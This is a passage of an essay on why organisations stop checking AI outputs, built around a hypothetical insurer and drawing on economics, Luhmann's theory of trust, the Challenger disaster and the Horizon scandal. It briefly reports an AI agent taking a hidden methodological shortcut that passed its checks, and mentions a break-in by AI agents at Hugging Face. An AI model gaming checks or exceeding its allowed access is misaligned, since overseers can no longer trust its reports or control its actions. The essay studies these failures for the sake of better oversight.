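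The exercise can't show that the clinician was checking rationally, because Huang and colleagues assumed this to estimate what success and failure were worth to the clinician. By their estimates, the clinician would do better without the AI. The recorded times were also longer with the AI than without it, and became shorter only after the researchers subtracted an estimate of the time spent using the interface. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to use such data, and it can't support much more than that.

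### Workers who don't know the error rate

The main model assumes that workers know how often the AI is right. Huang and colleagues also considered workers who believe its accuracy is 70% when it is really 65%. More workers then delegate when they shouldn't, and the institution is worse off in more cases. In the worked example, the skill level at which checking becomes worthwhile rises from 0.18 to 0.21, so some workers who ought to check stop doing so.

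If workers instead believe the AI is right only 60% of the time, more of them work by hand. This avoids some harmful delegation, but skilled checkers lose some of the benefit they would have got from the AI.

These beliefs are wrong by five percentage points and never change. Real workers can correct a mistaken belief by checking, but a worker who never checks may keep it for a long time. Suppose an update reduces the AI's accuracy from 65% to 50%. The worker with a skill of 0.1 and an effort cost of 2.5 would now do better working by hand, which is worth 2.0 to them, than delegating without checking, which is worth 1.0. If they still believe the old figure, they will keep delegating, and the institution will get 1.0 per task when it could get 6.75.

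Failures might eventually inform the worker, but only if news of them comes back, and at the insurer that took a complaint.

A check is worth more than the errors it catches, because it also shows whether the worker should go on accepting outputs. A rational person who was unsure of the error rate would therefore sometimes check even when the errors a single check was likely to catch didn't justify the effort. On the economic view, it can be rational to leave most claims unread, but it is much harder to justify reading none when the system changes every fortnight. However, most of the benefit of learning the error rate goes to an employee's colleagues who use the same system, so each may sensibly wait for someone else to check.

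People's beliefs about errors also depend on what the interface shows them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered questions with a language model's help and could check its responses through links or their own searches. Those who saw uncertainty ratings for relations within a response clicked fewer links than a baseline group. One participant said they hadn't verified anything because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information. Those who saw a rating for the whole output did less outside checking when the answer was right than when it was wrong, which is much closer to what a rational checker would do.

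Making checking easier may not be enough if people also copy one another. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated a network of users whose readiness to check depended partly on what they saw others do. Making checking easier did not by itself prevent widespread overreliance, because users still influenced one another. Making checks visible to others, or weakening the influence of people who didn't check, worked better. Nobody has fitted this simulation to data from real workplaces, but it shows how a calculation about one worker could miss the important influence of colleagues.

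### Best for the worker, bad for the employer

In the worked example, the worker with a skill of 0.1 gains 1.1 per task by delegating unchecked, while the institution loses 1.85. The worker saves all the effort but bears only part of the loss from failure. With the institution's stakes of 14 and 12, the same worker would narrowly prefer to work by hand, worth 5.0 to them, than to delegate with the best amount of checking, worth about 4.94.

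Even workers who are good at checking do less of it than would be best for the institution. If the worker with a skill of 1.0 raised their checking effort from 0.68 to the maximum, they would lose about 0.07 per task and the institution would gain about 0.49, so a small payment for checking could leave both better off.

In Huang and colleagues' model, rewarding verification makes more workers check, but only if the employer can observe the checking. The insurer could record whether an employee opened a letter, but not easily whether they read it properly. Employees paid for opening letters might open a great many, much as the flat bonus led people to work alone when they shouldn't have.

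The employer also can't always pass the consequences of errors to the AI's supplier. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) argues that a business can buy AI work without being able to transfer responsibility for the result. The argument is theoretical, but the insurer is a plausible example. The insurer sent the refusal letter, so the policyholder will complain to it, whichever company trained the intake model.

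At the insurer, the manager decides how many reviewers to hire, so the same conflict can arise one level up. If reviewers' wages come out of the claims budget but another department pays for complaints and legal costs, the manager can save money by leaving claims unchecked, even when this costs the company more overall. A manager who changes jobs every two years has even less reason to worry about errors that take three years to be discovered.

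Someone at the company could add up these costs and set a better rule, but they would need to know how often this fortnight's system is wrong, how many of its errors a reviewer would catch, and what each error costs. Finding that out takes checking, which also costs money. They could work out whether this checking is worthwhile, but that calculation needs estimates too, and at some point they have to accept a figure that nobody has checked.

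## Third view: trust has to replace understanding if anyone is to act

Someone who insisted on checking every figure before acting would never act. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought people face this problem all the time, and trust is one way they get round it. On this view, an insurer accepts outputs it doesn't understand because it has to rely on something before it can act. It may have been attentive, and it may never have compared the cost of checking with the cost of errors.

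### Luhmann's argument

In *Trust and Power*, Luhmann starts from the idea that the world offers more possibilities than anyone can respond to. Other people add to these possibilities, since each may do something unexpected.

To act, a person has to ignore most of what might happen. Lewis and Weigert (1985), in *Trust as a Social Reality*, explain this more plainly than Luhmann does. If people gave every possible future the same probability, they couldn't plan anything, so they have to treat most futures as though the probability were zero. Prediction justifies some of this, because people can study causes and rule out what is very unlikely, but nobody has the time or resources to do that for everything. For the rest, people rely on trust, which means living as if certain possible events won't happen.

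Luhmann writes that a person without any trust couldn't even get up in the morning. Distrust wouldn't protect them either, because a precaution against one danger relies on something else; for example, someone who locks the door against burglars trusts the lock.

On an ordinary morning, the claims manager could worry that the intake model has misread any of 2,000 letters, that the payment step is sending money to the wrong accounts, or that the supplier altered a model overnight. The manager has time to investigate one or two of these worries and has to work as if the others were groundless.

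More information narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Lewis and Weigert describe trust as a "leap" beyond what reason and experience warrant, and think people make it partly because they assume others are making it too. Trust in a large system, unlike trust in a friend, depends on whether "everything seems in proper order". A well-written refusal letter that cites a real policy clause gives that impression.

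Luhmann offers little direct evidence for the argument. Christian Morgner and Michael King acknowledge in their introduction to the revised English edition, *Trust and Power* (Luhmann, 2017), that he describes social processes in his own concepts and doesn't offer explanations as such. No researcher could test the argument by removing all trust from someone's life and seeing whether they still got out of bed. It is persuasive mainly because it's hard to imagine how anyone could examine everything.

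### Confidence and trust

*Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000), first published in 1988, distinguishes trust from confidence. Confidence is an expectation that people hold without considering alternatives. They go for a walk without expecting a car to leave the road and hit them. They ignore the possibility because it is rare and because they wouldn't know what else to do. Trust involves a choice. Parents who hire a babysitter could stay at home, but they go out knowing that the evening might go badly.

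The distinction depends on whether people think their own decision exposed them to a bad outcome, not on how probable that outcome is. That belief also affects how they react to disappointment. If a car hits the walker, the walker blames the driver. Parents who come home to a neglected child may blame the babysitter, but they will also regret their own choice.

Luhmann adds that people need trust only when the possible damage is greater than the advantage they hope for. Otherwise they can calculate. When the insurer leaves ordinary claims unread because a £5 check would save only £4, by this standard it is calculating rather than trusting its system. But if nobody has checked the estimates behind that calculation, the insurer has to trust whoever supplied them, or have confidence in them without thinking about it.

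Because the distinction depends on how people see their situation, confidence can turn into trust and back. Luhmann thought that elections turn some confidence in politicians into trust, at least for voters whose party wins. The trust reverts to confidence when people believe that voting changes nothing. Similarly, a sick person may see going to the doctor as a risky choice or as just what one does.

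People may not weigh risks as this account suggests. In *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, Frederiksen used interviews to study how people combine knowledge, familiarity and decisions when they trust each other. He concluded that trust and risk are better described as different ways of managing uncertainty than as parts of one decision. If he is right, people often trust a colleague without first considering and accepting the risk, and everyday trust may be closer to confidence than Luhmann's definition allows.

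### How the insurer forgets that it had a choice

Suppose the insurer bought its system three years ago, when a team of handlers still read every letter. The claims director compared the system's decisions with the team's, knew it would sometimes be wrong, and chose it because it was cheaper. She trusted it in Luhmann's sense. When the first mistaken refusals were discovered, she regretted automating refusals so soon and considered having the handlers decide them again.

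Since then the director and most of the handlers have left. The manager who receives the burst-pipe complaint has never known the insurer to work any other way, and mentions to colleagues, as a routine annoyance, that the system got one wrong. The insurer could still pay people to read letters, but nobody there now thinks of leaving them unread as a decision. Trust in the system has become confidence, although the system may be no more reliable than when the director bought it.

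The director's regret gave her a reason to reconsider, but the manager has no such reason, because people with confidence in a system don't see a decision to make. They "can only feel unhappy and complain about it", as Luhmann puts it. Some programmers who keep using AI tools whose accuracy they distrust may be in this position, if their employers leave them no other way to work.

Confidence can also turn back into trust. When the supplier's contract comes up for renewal, the manager has to compare the system with something else, and might then ask whether to use it for refusals at all. Bad news can have the same effect more abruptly. In Luhmann's example, people's confidence can collapse when they learn that scientists have falsified data.

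Unlike the director, the policyholder didn't choose the model that read her letter, and she probably didn't know it existed. She chose her insurer, perhaps on price, but she could only have had confidence in the model.

### When it is rational to depend on what one can't check

Luhmann explains why people depend on things they haven't checked, but not whether they are right to do so. Several philosophers have argued that they often are.

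John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), discussed a physics paper with 99 authors that measured the lifetime of a type of subatomic particle. No author could have done the experiment alone, and each had to rely on colleagues for parts of the work they couldn't judge. Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something because they have good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. People who insisted on working everything out for themselves would often end up with worse-founded beliefs.

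Paul Humphreys made a related point about computer simulations in the 2000s. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person if they don't know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. Some processes are opaque only because the person hasn't looked. Others are essentially opaque, meaning no human could know all the relevant steps, as when a simulation performs billions of operations. Scientists use such simulations anyway, and it would be strange to call them all irrational for doing so.

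Both kinds of opacity occur at the insurer. Perhaps nobody could follow how the billions of numbers in the intake model turn a letter into a record. But the manager was unaware of the shortened prompt simply because no one had mentioned it, and a page of instructions is easy to read. An organisation can mistakenly treat a whole AI system as unknowable because one part of it is.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something is to stop questioning it. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't keep wondering halfway up the cliff whether it will hold. Nguyen thinks people can trust objects in this way as well as other people, and that they have to, because their minds are too limited to question everything at once. He also thinks this trust leaves them vulnerable.

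People who need to stop questioning a system while they act can still question it at other times. A careful climber questions her rope while she is on the ground. Similarly, the insurer could accept the intake model's records during the working day and examine the model again after each fortnightly change.

### Is paralysis the only alternative?

Luhmann's person who can't get out of bed has lost trust in everything. An organisation deciding whether to rely on one AI system is in a much less desperate position. The insurer, for example, handled claims before it bought the system. People do have to leave most possibilities unexamined, but they still need some other way to decide which ones.

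Luhmann considered deriving rules of conduct from a choice between trust and chaos, but thought such rules were of questionable value. His method was to identify a problem and compare possible solutions. Mota (2016) writes in *Confiança e complexidade social em Niklas Luhmann* that the later chapters of Luhmann's book treat distrust as one of these solutions. A person who distrusts something also stops considering most possibilities, but acts on the bad ones. Lewis and Weigert write that distrust leads to suspicion, monitoring and the use of institutional safeguards, all of which are ways of acting.

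Luhmann still thought that trust should be the rule and distrust the exception. Mota reports that he considered trust psychologically easier and thought that distrust makes people depend heavily on a few pieces of information. Distrust also tends to confirm itself, because people who notice that someone distrusts them usually respond in kind. This last problem mostly disappears with software such as the intake model, which doesn't resent having all its work rechecked as a colleague might.

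In the later essay, Luhmann says a lack of trust "simply withdraws activities", which is much milder than paralysis. People put off medical treatment, and investors avoid risky investments. An insurer that distrusted its AI system would probably settle claims more slowly or at greater expense. The insurer could weigh that loss against the harm from mistaken refusals, as the economic view recommends.

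People can also find it convenient to say they had no choice when they did. In *The Politics of Trust*, Husted and Just (2022) criticise research on organisations for largely assuming that trust is good and neglecting its political side, including that it may serve managers' interests at the expense of the common good. If a manager says that nobody could run a modern insurer without trusting AI, a colleague might ask what the company would do if the system were unavailable for a month.

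### Narrowing, sampling, delaying and refusing

An organisation that doesn't want to trust a system fully has at least four other options.

| Option | What the insurer could do | Practical when | Difficult when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the use | Let the system pay claims, but have staff decide every refusal | Staff can tell beforehand which outputs could do most harm | Almost any output could do serious harm |
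| Sample | Compare some decisions with the original letters | Errors recur, and reviewers can recognise them | One missed error could be disastrous |
| Delay | Run each new prompt alongside the old one before using it for decisions | Waiting does little harm | People need an answer at once |
| Refuse | Handle claims by hand | The organisation still has the skills and staff | The people who knew how have left |

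Limiting review to refusals looks promising here. If 300 of the 2,000 daily claims end in a refusal, spending ten minutes on each letter would take 50 hours a day, which requires about six full-time reviewers instead of 42. One of them would have read the burst-pipe letter. The reviewers would miss claims that the system wrongly paid, but the insurer would bear those losses, not a family with a flooded kitchen.

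How much harm a delay does depends on what the insurer delays. Holding every payment for three days would hurt people who need a plumber, but a new prompt can wait a few days with little harm because the old one keeps working.

Organisations that distrust a system can also check it at machine speed. Anthropic, for example, screens its agents' actions with an automated monitor, but it then has to rely on the monitor. Lewis and Weigert point out that no safeguard is foolproof, so people always end up relying on some kind of trust. People can still choose what to trust, and a simple, thoroughly tested safeguard may deserve more trust than the system it guards.

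Competition can rule out some of these options. If rival insurers settle claims within an hour, customers may leave a company that takes three days, even if it makes fewer mistakes. Each company then has a reason to drop its checks, even if it would rather everyone kept them. This is a serious constraint on any one insurer, but less so on the industry, because a regulator could require every insurer to have a person read each refusal. No insurer would then lose customers to a less careful rival.

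Much of the necessity an employee faces under a deadline similarly comes from what the organisation did, or didn't do, when it had time. Mota quotes a remark from one of Luhmann's later books that in the modern world not deciding is also a decision. On the morning after a storm, with 10,000 claims waiting, the manager may have no practical choice but to let the system decide. But months earlier, someone could have arranged for former handlers to help in an emergency.

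### Who understood, and who is answerable?

Another objection accepts that people must depend on one another but denies that depending on an AI system is the same. When a patient takes a doctor's advice, the doctor may be relying on a textbook, and its author on researchers who studied the evidence. Hardwig's argument works because somebody at the end of this chain has good reasons for the belief. The insurer's manager relies on the assessment model's decision, which was based on the intake model's record. If nobody examined how the intake model makes its records, the chain may never reach anyone with good reasons.

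Other people's trust can't fill this gap. Mota reports Luhmann's view that the rational basis of trust in systems is the trust of others, as when people rely on money because everyone else does. That makes sense for money, which works only because people accept it, but an intake model doesn't become more accurate when more insurers use it. If 200 insurers each chose it because the other 199 had, their agreement wouldn't be evidence that it works.

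Trust in experts also depends on whether they can be held to account. Mota retells an example that the political scientist Russell Hardin took from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer repeatedly lends official money to a merchant, who trades with it and returns it with a share of the profit. Each can rely on the other as long as both want the arrangement to continue. When the officer loses his command and asks for the last 4,500 roubles back, the merchant denies ever borrowing the money. Luhmann similarly thought that trust grows best between people who expect to have to face each other again.

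The intake model's supplier has a stake in keeping the insurer's business, though the model itself does not. The supplier can therefore provide some of the basis for trust that Hardin and Luhmann described, but it will mostly care about how the model performs across all its customers and may never hear about a single kitchen claim.

Institutions can make somebody answerable even when nobody involved understands the product. Lewis and Weigert point out that people buy appliances from strangers because a corporation offers a warranty, and sell houses to strangers because the state will enforce the contract. Similarly, the policyholder can complain to the insurer and, if necessary, take it to court. This protects her reasonably well, but it does much less for anyone among the 18,000 other claimants who was wrongly refused and believed the decision. Liability gives the insurer a reason to look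 for the fault but doesn't help it work out where the fault is.

### Can testing stand in for understanding?

The best reply to this objection is that nobody needs to understand a system if somebody has tested it properly. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't explain how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Doctors weren't irrational to prescribe it in the meantime. The philosopher Alex John London used similar examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that, for medical AI too, careful evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation.

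A clinical trial compares patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't. If the drug works, more of the first group get better, whether or not anyone knows the mechanism. Hardwig's chain can therefore end with the people who ran the trial, because they have good reasons to believe that the drug works even if they don't know how. This answer seems sound in principle, and it means that the manager can rationally rely on an intake model that no one understands.

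However, doctors prescribe the same compound that researchers tested, and a trial's results apply best to patients like those who took part. Drug regulators also collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, and can order the manufacturer to withdraw it. An insurer relying on testing in this way would need many test letters like the policyholder's, and someone responsible for running them through every new version of the intake step. If nobody tested the shortened prompt before it went into use, the insurer was relying on the performance of a prompt it had replaced nine days before the policyholder's claim arrived.

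## Fourth view: organisations drift into default trust step by step

Suppose the insurer once had a rule that staff must test every new prompt on a set of old letters before using it. Someone corrects a spelling mistake in the intake prompt and skips the test because such a small change seems unlikely to matter. Nothing goes wrong. A month later, somebody skips the test for a slightly bigger change, and after a year most people do. By the time a colleague shortens the prompt, skipping the test is normal, although nobody decided to drop the rule.

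In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People come to treat a departure from a safety rule as normal because nothing bad has followed. If she is right, an organisation can come to trust a system's outputs by default over several years, even if its staff are attentive and sensible at every step.

### The Challenger launch

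On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped from one of its booster rockets through a joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed.

Engineers had known for years that gas could damage these rings. The joint's design allowed for no damage, but after a flight in 1981 they found that one ring had eroded. They studied it, estimated how much erosion a ring could survive, and concluded that it was safe to fly. When they found more erosion after later flights, they went through much the same steps. NASA formally recorded the risk and accepted it, and each safe return seemed to confirm the engineers' judgement. They came to expect damage that the original design had ruled out, and later somewhat worse damage.

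The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against it because they feared that the O-rings would fail in the below-freezing temperatures forecast. Managers overruled them. By then, as Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, the burden of proof had reversed, and anyone who wanted to stop a flight had to show that it was unsafe.

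The managers were experienced, followed NASA's procedures, and sincerely believed the launch was safe. Vaughan rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. Her explanation also doesn't depend on one person making a bad miscalculation, because each decision went only a little further than the one before. The last decision was far from the original rule, but nobody ever had to approve the whole change at once.

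The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. *Challenger*'s last launch was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the programme would still have had about a 38% chance of completing the first 24 without one.

### Four mechanisms, and whether they transfer to AI

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms drawn from Vaughan and related writers are now at work in companies that develop AI. Besides *Challenger*, they discuss Three Mile Island and the 2018 and 2019 crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which faulty sensor data caused software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

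| Mechanism | In the earlier accidents | Claimed parallel in AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure: safety work comes to look like delay | NASA's launch had already slipped several times | Companies and countries are racing, so an evaluation that holds up a release is costly |
| False assurance: people take the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Shuttles kept returning with eroded O-rings | Each model released without catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
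| Structural secrecy: the division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act | Operators at Three Mile Island handled small anomalies informally, without reporting them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight: the overseer comes to depend on the overseen | Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

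The historical evidence is good. Barkett and colleagues chose these accidents because investigators had studied them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in all five industries it covered, including rail and healthcare. NASA was therefore probably not unusual, although researchers who study normalised deviance may pick places where they expect to find it.

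The evidence about AI companies is much weaker. Barkett and colleagues rely mainly on published commentary, the public resignations of safety researchers, and the fact that the companies set their own rules. They did not observe any company from the inside, and they acknowledge that the same facts would fit organisations that are learning and adapting under difficult conditions. They also mention the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but an accident doesn't by itself show that drift came before it.

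They do propose that researchers tell drift from learning by comparing successive versions of each company's safety policy. The changes would suggest learning if they follow new safety findings, and drift if they follow competitors' moves. Until someone does this, drift in AI companies is little more than a reasonable hypothesis.

The word "deviance" is also hard to apply to AI companies, because they often have no settled standard to violate, whereas the eroded O-rings violated a design standard. Barkett and colleagues think this makes matters worse, because whatever the companies do becomes the standard. That may be true, but it also leaves outsiders with no baseline for measuring drift. An organisation that only uses AI is often easier to judge. The insurer's staff read every letter before the system took over, so anyone can compare its current practice with its earlier one.

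### How full review disappears at the insurer

During a six-month pilot, the insurer's 42 handlers still read every letter. They found mistakes in about one claim in 100, so reading the rest looked like a waste of time.

The claims director therefore moved to review by exception, in which handlers would read only the claims that the automated check flagged as doubtful, about 200 a day. At ten minutes a claim, this took about four people. The insurer kept the other 38 at first in case of trouble, but none came, and at the next budget round nobody could justify keeping them on. Some moved to other departments, and the insurer didn't replace those who left.

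Later, a change to the automated check raised the number of flagged claims to 320 a day. The new manager hired no more reviewers and gave each of the four a target of 80 claims a day, which left six minutes per claim. Reading the original letter takes most of the ten minutes a proper review needs, so the reviewers began comparing the decision with the intake record instead, a comparison the automated check had already made. The insurer continued to report, accurately, that a person reviewed every flagged claim.

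*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) describes this stage in general terms. When AI speeds up production, organisations raise the quotas for checking its output, and professionals start to look for the expected features of a good output instead of judging whether it is right. Managers see the work going through smoothly and raise the quotas again. The paper gives no data for this, and its main claim, that norms can't govern current language models at all, is far more contentious. But the argument about quotas doesn't depend on that claim, and it fits the economic view, since a reviewer who meets the target faces few of the consequences of a missed error.

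Finally, the insurer loses the skill, as experienced reviewers retire and their replacements have only ever seen flagged claims. If somebody suggests reading every letter again after the burst-pipe complaint, the insurer will have neither the people to do it nor anyone to train them.

| Step | What going back would take | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
| Review by exception | A new instruction to the handlers | Easy while they are still there |
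| Staffing cut to match | Hiring and training 38 people | Hard, and it would take months |
| Targets set by throughput | A lower target and about three more reviewers | Fairly easy, though habits may persist |
| No one left with the time or skill | Rebuilding expertise, perhaps with help from outside | Very hard |

The insurer can easily undo review by exception until it cuts staff, so introducing it looks like a safe experiment. But it saves almost no money until the insurer makes those cuts. Different managers may introduce the review and cut the staff a year apart, and the one who cuts the staff may think the risky decision was made long ago. Sarma thinks organisations can restore people's judgement by redesigning their work, but that is much cheaper while some experienced staff remain.

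### When every team assumes that another has checked

Having several layers makes each of these steps easier to accept, because another layer always seems to cover the gap. The colleague who shortened the intake prompt could expect the automated check to catch any mistakes, and whoever runs the check could assume that the intake team had tested its prompt. The reviewers assume that unflagged claims are fine, and the model's supplier assumes that its customers test the model on their own documents. Each assumption is reasonable, but together they mean that nobody compares the letter with the record.

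Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Routine office work is very different from an emergency among strangers, but colleagues in different departments may know even less about what the others are doing.

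Adding checks can then let more errors through. Suppose the insurer has one careful check that misses 10% of errors. It adds two more, and everyone relaxes until each check misses half. Even if the three checks miss errors independently, 12.5% of errors get past all of them. The checks won't be independent if they all use the same intake record.

Prosecutors may soon face a similar problem. They have to look for evidence that might help the defence, and Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* discusses using AI to search collections that may contain millions of records. Some decisions about relevance then depend on how a supplier trained its model and ranks documents, which the prosecutors did not choose and may not understand. If the search misses an innocuous-looking email that would have cleared the defendant, then the prosecutor, the person who wrote the prompt and the supplier can each blame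 somebody else.

### Responsible without the means

Organisations often respond to this by making one person responsible for overseeing the system. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, examines what that person would need. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well AI agents perform ordinary research tasks, and interviewed people who build, use and study agents.

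They conclude that an overseer must know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, have some control over it, and be able to step in before a failure does harm. In the systems they observed, builders mostly provided ways to step in, such as pause buttons and approval prompts. Builders gave less attention to helping people understand what the agent had done, although these controls are of little use to people who can't tell when to use them.

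In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the limits the scientists had set. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had worked. They also described an error that shifts every label in a recording by one video frame, because two programming languages start counting from different numbers. The resulting graph can still look plausible.

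These scientists had the expertise to recognise a bad method, and the purpose of their project was to look for mistakes. A claims reviewer with six minutes per claim is much worse placed to find them. If the reviewer also has no power to overturn a refusal or suspend a prompt, noticing a mistake may achieve nothing. Passi and Singh warn that people in this position become "moral crumple zones", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for a failure that others shaped, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only when they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise to do it, and that they specify who may stop a process, demand a rerun or contest an output.

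The fieldwork shows in detail how hard it is even for experts to see what an agent did. It provides less evidence about employees who lack authority, because the scientists were running their own tests. The warning about blame is plausible, but the laboratory cases don't really test it.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office and criminal courts both came to trust the accounting system Horizon by default. The Post Office introduced the system, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches from 1999. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that the software was faulty and made money appear to be missing. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches liable for these shortfalls. Many of them later said the Post Office had told them that nobody else was having such problems.

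Some subpostmasters paid sums they did not owe, and others went to prison for theft, fraud or false accounting. The official Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry summarises its findings on what they suffered in *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). Its chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, called their suffering "disastrous". He found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

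Counts of the cases vary. The government refers to hundreds of wrongful convictions, The Independent reports around 1,000 between 1999 and 2015, and BBC News reports that more than 900 subpostmasters faced false accusations. In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing hundreds of convictions by statute.

The law had made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the history. Under a 1984 Act, anyone who relied on a computer document in court had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this requirement. It accepted an argument that most computer errors are either easy to detect or come from data entered incorrectly.

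Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working correctly. But subpostmasters saw little more than the figures on a screen, while Fujitsu held the records of known faults.

Some of this resembles drift. Lawmakers replaced a demanding rule with a convenient assumption, and each conviction could then seem to confirm that Horizon was reliable, even when a subpostmaster had pleaded guilty only to avoid a more serious charge. But Vaughan's explanation applies to people who sincerely believe what they are doing is safe. The inquiry concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty, yet they maintained it was accurate. At the end of November 2026, the police investigation was focusing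 on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*. Drift may explain how the assumption became routine, but it doesn't excuse anyone who kept defending it after seeing evidence against it.

Reform of the presumption has been slow. The ministry invited views on it from January to April 2025. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, describes an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. In a Lords debate in February 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a supporter of the change argued that a lone defendant can hardly look inside a corporation's black box. The presumption was still in place when the Lords debated the bill again in March, according to Parallel Parliament. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*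 reports that a minister has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

The government has moved faster on compensation. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, the Horizon schemes had paid over £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026. In October the government set closing dates for the remaining schemes and announced an investigation into software that branches had used before Horizon, but these measures did not change the rule of evidence.

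Horizon was conventional software, so programmers could in principle find the faulty code and explain the wrong figures. The case is relevant to AI because of how the Post Office treated the output. It assumed its system was right and left the accused to prove otherwise, without the records they needed. The insurer's policyholder would be in a similar position if she had to show that a change to a prompt had caused the refusal.

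AI also makes it less clear what the courts should presume. The ministry wants any reform to cover AI. Probable Futures, a research project at Northumbria University, told the ministry that the current rule is outdated because criminal justice now uses systems whose outputs are probabilities. A court might ask whether the insurer's intake model was working correctly when it read the burst-pipe letter. The model was working as it usually did with that prompt, but it got the cause wrong.

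### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Organisations often relax rules, and usually no disaster follows. Suppose 1,000 companies stop making a certain check and ten of them later have a disaster. An investigator who studies only those ten will find the missing check in every case and may conclude that dropping it was reckless, even though the other 990 dropped it without disaster. Many of the companies may have been right to drop it, if the check cost more than it saved. Barkett and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the full evidence for drift exists only after the failure it predicts.

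This is a good objection to inferring from a disaster alone that every step towards it was foolish, but the evidence is sometimes available beforehand. On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, the engineers and managers looked at the temperatures of earlier flights on which the O-rings had suffered damage, and saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission later added the flights without damage. Heat or gas had damaged O-rings on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Anyone with the records could have made that comparison before the launch. This suggests that miscalculation played a larger part than an explanation based only on drift allows, although a whole group of people missed the pattern.

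Research on high-reliability organisations offers a more practical reply. These organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. In *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld argued that staff in these organisations are preoccupied with failure. They treat small errors as evidence about the whole system, and don't take a quiet period as proof that it is safe. In one example, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck. The crew sent all airborne aircraft to bases on land until they found the tool, and the next day he was commended at a ceremony.

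People who work this way can ask what they learned that justified relaxing a rule, without having to predict which relaxed rule will lead to disaster. At the insurer, six months of full review gave the director some evidence for moving to review by exception, but the only basis for the staffing cut was the absence of trouble. If 2% of the insurer's 300 daily refusals were wrong, and one in 50 of the policyholders wrongly refused complained, the insurer would receive about one justified complaint every eight working days, which a manager could easily mistake for ordinary grumbling.

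This research also selects its cases by outcome, since it studies organisations that have done well. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the apparently excellent record of the US nuclear weapons command and found a series of near misses, some of which safety measures had helped to cause. High reliability is also expensive, because it takes constant training and spare staff. The insurer probably won't pay for all that, but each time it drops a check, it could write down the evidence for the decision and what finding would reverse it. For this to be much use, it would need to do so before the staffing cut, while it still has handlers who can go back to reading letters.

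## First dispute: is default trust earned by the record?

The claims director moved to review by exception after six months of full review. Many people who use AI could similarly argue that they check less now because they checked closely at first and the outputs were mostly right. Critics reply that people who have stopped looking can't know whether the outputs are still right.

All four views predict that people check less as they gain experience with a system, so a fall in checking doesn't favour any of them. They differ about which checks people give up and whether giving them up is a mistake.

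| View | Checking as experience grows | Is the change a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Falls after long runs of correct outputs and when people are busy, even if errors would be serious | Yes, because people miss errors they meant to catch |
| Economic | Falls where the system has done well and errors are cheap, and rises again after an error or an update | Not for the person who checks, though it may be for their employer or customers |
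| Social necessity | People stop thinking of checking as a choice, so good or bad results make little difference | No, if they had no practical alternative |
| Drift | Falls in small steps, each taken because nothing went wrong after the last | Perhaps not at any one step, but the total change may be |

### More automatic approval and more interruption

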